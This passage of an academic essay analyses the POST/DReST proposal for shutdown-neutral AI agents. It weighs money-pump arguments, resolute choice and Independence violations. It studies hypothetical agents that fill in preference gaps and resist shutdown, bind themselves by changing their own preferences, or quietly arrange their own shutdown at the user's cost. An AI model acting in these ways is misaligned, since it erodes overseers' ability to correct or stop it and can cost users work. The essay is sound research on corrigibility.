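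Thorstad is therefore right that the loss has no upper limit, though we can't learn from the gridworlds how often a working agent would face such choices. Those choices may be common for language-model agents, which often decide when a job is finished. Cullen and colleagues suggest that companies could train such agents with DReST by letting them stop, ask for more time or spend resources to keep running. No experiment has yet measured how much work an agent trained this way would complete if it could stop at any point.

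## Whether preference gaps survive a sequence of choices

An agent that can stop at any point makes a series of choices about how long to run, and the series can go badly even if no single choice contradicts the agent's preferences. Suppose a POST agent is about to start trajectory [5] when someone offers it two trades. It can swap [5] for [0, 4], and if it does, it can then swap [0, 4] for [4].

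1. The agent has no preference between [5] and [0, 4], because they have different lengths, so it may accept the first trade.
2. It has no preference between [0, 4] and [4] for the same reason, so it may accept the second.
3. It now has [4]. But [4] and [5] have the same length, and it prefers [5], which it could have kept by refusing to trade.

If the agent tosses a coin to decide each trade, it ends with [5] half the time, [0, 4] a quarter of the time and [4] a quarter of the time. It prefers none of these outcomes to [5], and it considers [4] worse. The loss can be any size, because a POST agent's gaps have no limit. For example, the agent could swap [1000] for [0, 4] and then [0, 4] for [0].

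Neutrality about lives allows the same thing. Suppose a planner is choosing among policies before the fifth person in Broome's example exists. She may switch from a policy that leads to world A to one that leads to world D, since neither world is better. World E is D without the fifth person. Since that person's existence is neutral, she may then switch to a policy that leads to E, even though E is worse than A.

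Thornley discusses a worry he finds in the work of Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky that capable agents will notice this danger and fill in their preference gaps to avoid it. An agent that did so would again usually have a reason either to prevent shutdown or to seek it.

### From a possible loss to a certain one

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argues that losses like this show that incomplete preferences are irrational. He admits that the two trades would be a poor way to exploit anyone, since the agent may keep [0, 4]. But if the agent accepts both trades, it has knowingly ended up with less than it could have kept, so he thinks one of its choices must have been a mistake. He concludes that it was the first, because by the second choice [5] was no longer available and the agent didn't prefer [0, 4] to [4]. He also thinks that whether a choice is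 rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so accepting the first trade was a mistake even if the agent goes on to keep [0, 4].

Gustafsson concludes that a rational agent takes precautions. It refuses to give up what it has for a choice that might leave it with something worse and can't leave it with anything it prefers. This protects it from the two trades, but not from a longer series. Suppose the agent starts with [5] and knows that it will get these offers:

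| Step | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ends with [4] | goes to step 2 |
| 2 | ends with [3] | goes to step 3 |
| 3 | ends with [0, 4] | goes to step 4 |
| 4 | ends with [0, 3] | keeps [5] |

The agent can keep [5] by refusing every offer. To see what a cautious agent does instead, we start from the last step.

- **Step 4:** It has no preference between [0, 3] and [5], so it may choose either.
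- **Step 3:** Refusing might lead to [0, 3], which is worse than [0, 4], and can't lead to anything it prefers to [0, 4]. It accepts [0, 4].
- **Step 2:** Refusing therefore leads to [0, 4]. It has no preference between that and [3], so it may choose either.
- **Step 1:** Refusing might lead to [3], which is worse than [4], and can't lead to anything it prefers to [4]. It accepts [4].

The agent now ends with [4] every time. For gaps in general, the argument needs the further premise that a gap that survives a worsening of one option also survives some worsening of the other. A POST agent's gaps meet this condition because they survive every change.

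Thornley also cites Gustafsson's newer paper, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, as a source of money pumps against incomplete preferences. Behaviour matters here because Thornley defines POST by an agent's choices. Gustafsson grants in his book that relabelling an agent's exact ties as gaps would not make it easier to exploit. To do that, the gaps must change what the agent does when an option gets worse. A POST agent sometimes chooses [0, 4] over [5], sometimes chooses [4] over [0, 4], and never chooses [4] over [5]. That pattern is enough to make the two-trade loss possible, regardless of what happens inside the agent.

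### Whether past choices may matter

The certain loss depends on step 4, where the agent might choose [0, 3] just after turning down [0, 4]. It can avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Of the five possible results, the agent rules out [4] and [3], because [5] is better, and [0, 3], because [0, 4] is better. It then picks at random between [5] and [0, 4] and follows the plan that leads there, so it never ends with something worse than what it gave up. Thornley relies on resolute choice to answer the money pumps, and Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formally states how incomplete preferences can avoid them.

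The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* asks why agents in these arguments should act as if they had no memory. Gustafsson allows them to remember, but he thinks their memories give them no reason to choose differently. At step 4, the agent can't get [0, 4] whatever it does. On his view, having turned it down is a sunk cost, and only the remaining options should count.

One of the best-known examples on the other side comes from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, so an option that is no longer available seems to affect what the mother should do. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving Benjamin the treat after he lost the toss is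 a different outcome from giving it to him after he won. He doesn't think an agent can reasonably care in the same way about whether it once turned down [0, 4].

Rabinowicz, who defends the neutral range for lives, questions a different step. He thinks a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Applied to the two trades, his idea is that a ranking that favours long runs puts [0, 4] above [5], and one that favours short runs puts [4] above [0, 4], so an agent undecided between these rankings can defend each trade. It can't defend making both, because neither ranking puts [4] above [5]. Gustafsson answers that a rule that only the whole series can break doesn't help an agent that makes one choice at a time. But an agent that adopts a plan does know what to do at each step.

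Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. Some require the agent to act against its preferences, which he thinks is irrational. Others require it to change its preferences, which he counts as a success for the money-pump argument. The form that suits a POST agent requires neither, because the agent follows its plan only as long as it doesn't prefer to depart from it. At step 4, it has no preference for [0, 3] over [5], so it can keep [5] without acting against any preference.

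Gustafsson objects to this form on the grounds that it wouldn't be irrational to abandon the plan at step 4 either. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that keeping [5] would be a mistake. He also says that the agent should take precautions at step 3 even if it is certain that it would keep [5] at step 4. This is hard to accept, because an agent that is certain to keep [5] risks nothing by refusing [0, 4].

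Designers don't have to settle the dispute, because Gustafsson's question is different from theirs. He wants to know which preferences are rational in every possible situation, so he thinks the likelihood of meeting such a series of offers is irrelevant. He doesn't claim that incomplete preferences tend to have bad effects. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires agents to satisfy some axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. A money-pump argument supports the second claim only if advanced agents will behave as the argument assumes. An agent can clearly make a plan and stick to it, and Thornley argues that an agent trained to do so would have no reason to fill in its preference gaps.

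This removes one motive for completing preferences, but it doesn't show that training will produce agents that stick to plans. An agent could also avoid ending with [4] by acquiring a definite preference about length, and training against waste might encourage either solution. DReST at least discourages such a preference, because it lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The gridworld agents made several moves in each run, but the experiments didn't include trades designed to exploit a preference gap.

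### Whether plans fill in the gaps

Sticking to a plan might itself turn preference gaps into preferences. An agent that has given up [5] for [0, 4] and sticks to its plan will always refuse [4]. If we look only at that choice, the agent seems to prefer a long run to a short one, which would violate POST.

Such refusals can accumulate within a series. After giving up [5], the agent refuses every short run worth less than 5, and after giving up [100], it refuses every short run worth less than 100. But it could just as easily have kept the short run at the start, and then it would have refused the inferior long runs. So the agent still chooses the length of its run at random, but only once, at the start.

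An agent that plans ahead scores 1 on both measures used in the gridworld experiments, Neutrality and Usefulness. An agent that tosses a coin over each of the two trades gets a long run only a quarter of the time, so its Neutrality is 0.81. It also sometimes ends with [4] when it could have had [5], so its Usefulness is 0.95.

Neutrality is less well protected if the agent makes no plan and only refuses anything worse than what it has already given up. If someone offers up to three times to swap [5] for [0, 4], and the agent tosses a coin each time, it ends with the long run seven times out of eight. An agent that settles on a length at the start and sticks to it still runs long only half the time. The coin-tossing agent never breaks its rule, and no single choice shows a preference about length. Repeated offers of a short run would shorten its operating time in the same way. This could matter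 for language-model agents, which may have to decide repeatedly whether a job is finished.

An agent can also avoid the pump by keeping whatever it already has when it lacks a preference. Thornley notes that the researcher John Wentworth defines a lack of preference in this way. Such an agent would refuse to swap [5] for [0, 4] or [0, 4] for [5], so its operating time would depend on which run it started with. Thornley objects that in some choices, no option is obviously the one the agent already has.

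Plans also require some memory, but DReST works only if agents can't remember which lengths they chose in earlier rounds. Designers can meet both requirements if agents remember what happened in the current series of choices but not in previous series.

If Thornley is right that every option in deployment has some chance of every length, the pump should stop working there. Suppose each of the three runs has a one in a thousand chance of having the other length: [5] might become [5, 0], [0, 4] might stop at [0], and [4] might become [4, 0]. Under Neutrality+, with rewards on the same scale at both lengths, the options score 10, 4 and 8 respectively. The agent's preferences among these options are complete, so it always refuses the first trade.

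### Plans that change with the news

Uncertainty causes a different problem over time, because neutral agents violate Independence. In Thornley's example, the agent prefers X, which usually gives a short run, to Y, which usually gives a long one. But if each has an even chance of being replaced by Z, a long run that earns only 1, the agent prefers the mixture with Y. The same example can be turned into a series of choices by tossing a coin first. The agent gets Z if the coin lands heads and chooses between X and Y if it lands tails. Before the toss, a plan to choose Y scores 3.78 under Neutrality+ and a plan to choose X scores 2.83. After tails, X scores 7 and Y scores 6, so the agent chooses X.

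The agent changes its mind although it learns nothing new about X or Y from the toss. Before the toss, it would give up to 0.47 of its first reward to make sure it later chose Y. This is a problem for shutdown because Y makes a long run four times as likely as X does, and gives one unit less reward if the run is long.

Thornley notes that violating Independence can also expose an agent to money pumps, and that the agent might change its preferences to escape them. If it came to prefer Y to X, it would resist shutdown whenever resisting gave Y and allowing shutdown gave X.

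"Managing the news" has the same structure. In the earlier example, where the possible runs were [1, 1, 0], [1, 1] and [1, 1, 3], the agent changed the odds before a coin toss and so raised the average value of a three-timestep run from 2.5 to 3.33. Thornley's main reply is that the agent has to bind itself in advance. Suppose it learns that [1, 1, 0] is no longer possible, and one timestep has passed. The remaining lotteries might be

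- leave the odds alone: [1] with probability 0.8, [1, 3] with probability 0.2
- change the odds: [0] with probability 0.2, [0, 3] with probability 0.8

Leaving the odds alone is better at both lengths, so the Neutrality condition requires it.

This reply limits how resolute the agent can be. An agent that stuck to every plan could bind itself just by deciding to, without spending any resources in advance. Before the toss, it would plan to choose Y, and after tails it would still choose Y even though it then preferred X. So designers need agents that follow a plan when there is a preference gap between it and the alternative, but drop the plan once they prefer the alternative. Such an agent keeps [5] at step 4 of the money pump, because it doesn't prefer [0, 3], and chooses X after tails, because it does prefer X. Training an agent to stick to every plan would protect its preference gaps but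 make it more willing to resist shutdown.

Thornley's other replies concern agents that bind themselves in some other way or change their own preferences. Under the Neutrality condition, an agent chooses the method that gives up the least reward, even if that method makes immediate shutdown very likely. In his example, one method leaves a first reward of 0 and a 1% chance of immediate shutdown, and another leaves a first reward of 0.5 and a 99% chance. If the agent isn't shut down immediately, the two methods otherwise lead to the same results. The agent chooses the second method, so people nearly always shut it down before the binding or the change in preferences can have any effect. This reply depends on the method that gives up the least reward also being the easiest for people to notice.

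If the method that sacrifices the least reward is hard to notice, he expects the agent to arrange for its run to end at once unless it learns that it will get the best outcome. A variation on the coin example shows why. Suppose the agent could make nearly all the runs that would have been [1, 1, 0] stop after two timesteps, leaving only a one in a thousand chance of [1, 1, 0]. Two-timestep runs would still be worth 2, and three-timestep runs would be worth 4.97 on average, since almost all would be [1, 1, 3]. Also raising the probability of [1, 1, 3] from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase that average only to 4.99. The agent wouldn't raise the probability if doing so meant giving up more than about 0.01 of its first reward.

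Thornley considers this fairly benign, because the agent has little left to gain by preventing shutdown. The user could still lose a lot. The agent would make the same arrangement if the third timestep were worth 2 in the runs it cut short, and it would then lose that reward about half the time. It would be arranging its own shutdown, which designers also wanted to rule out.
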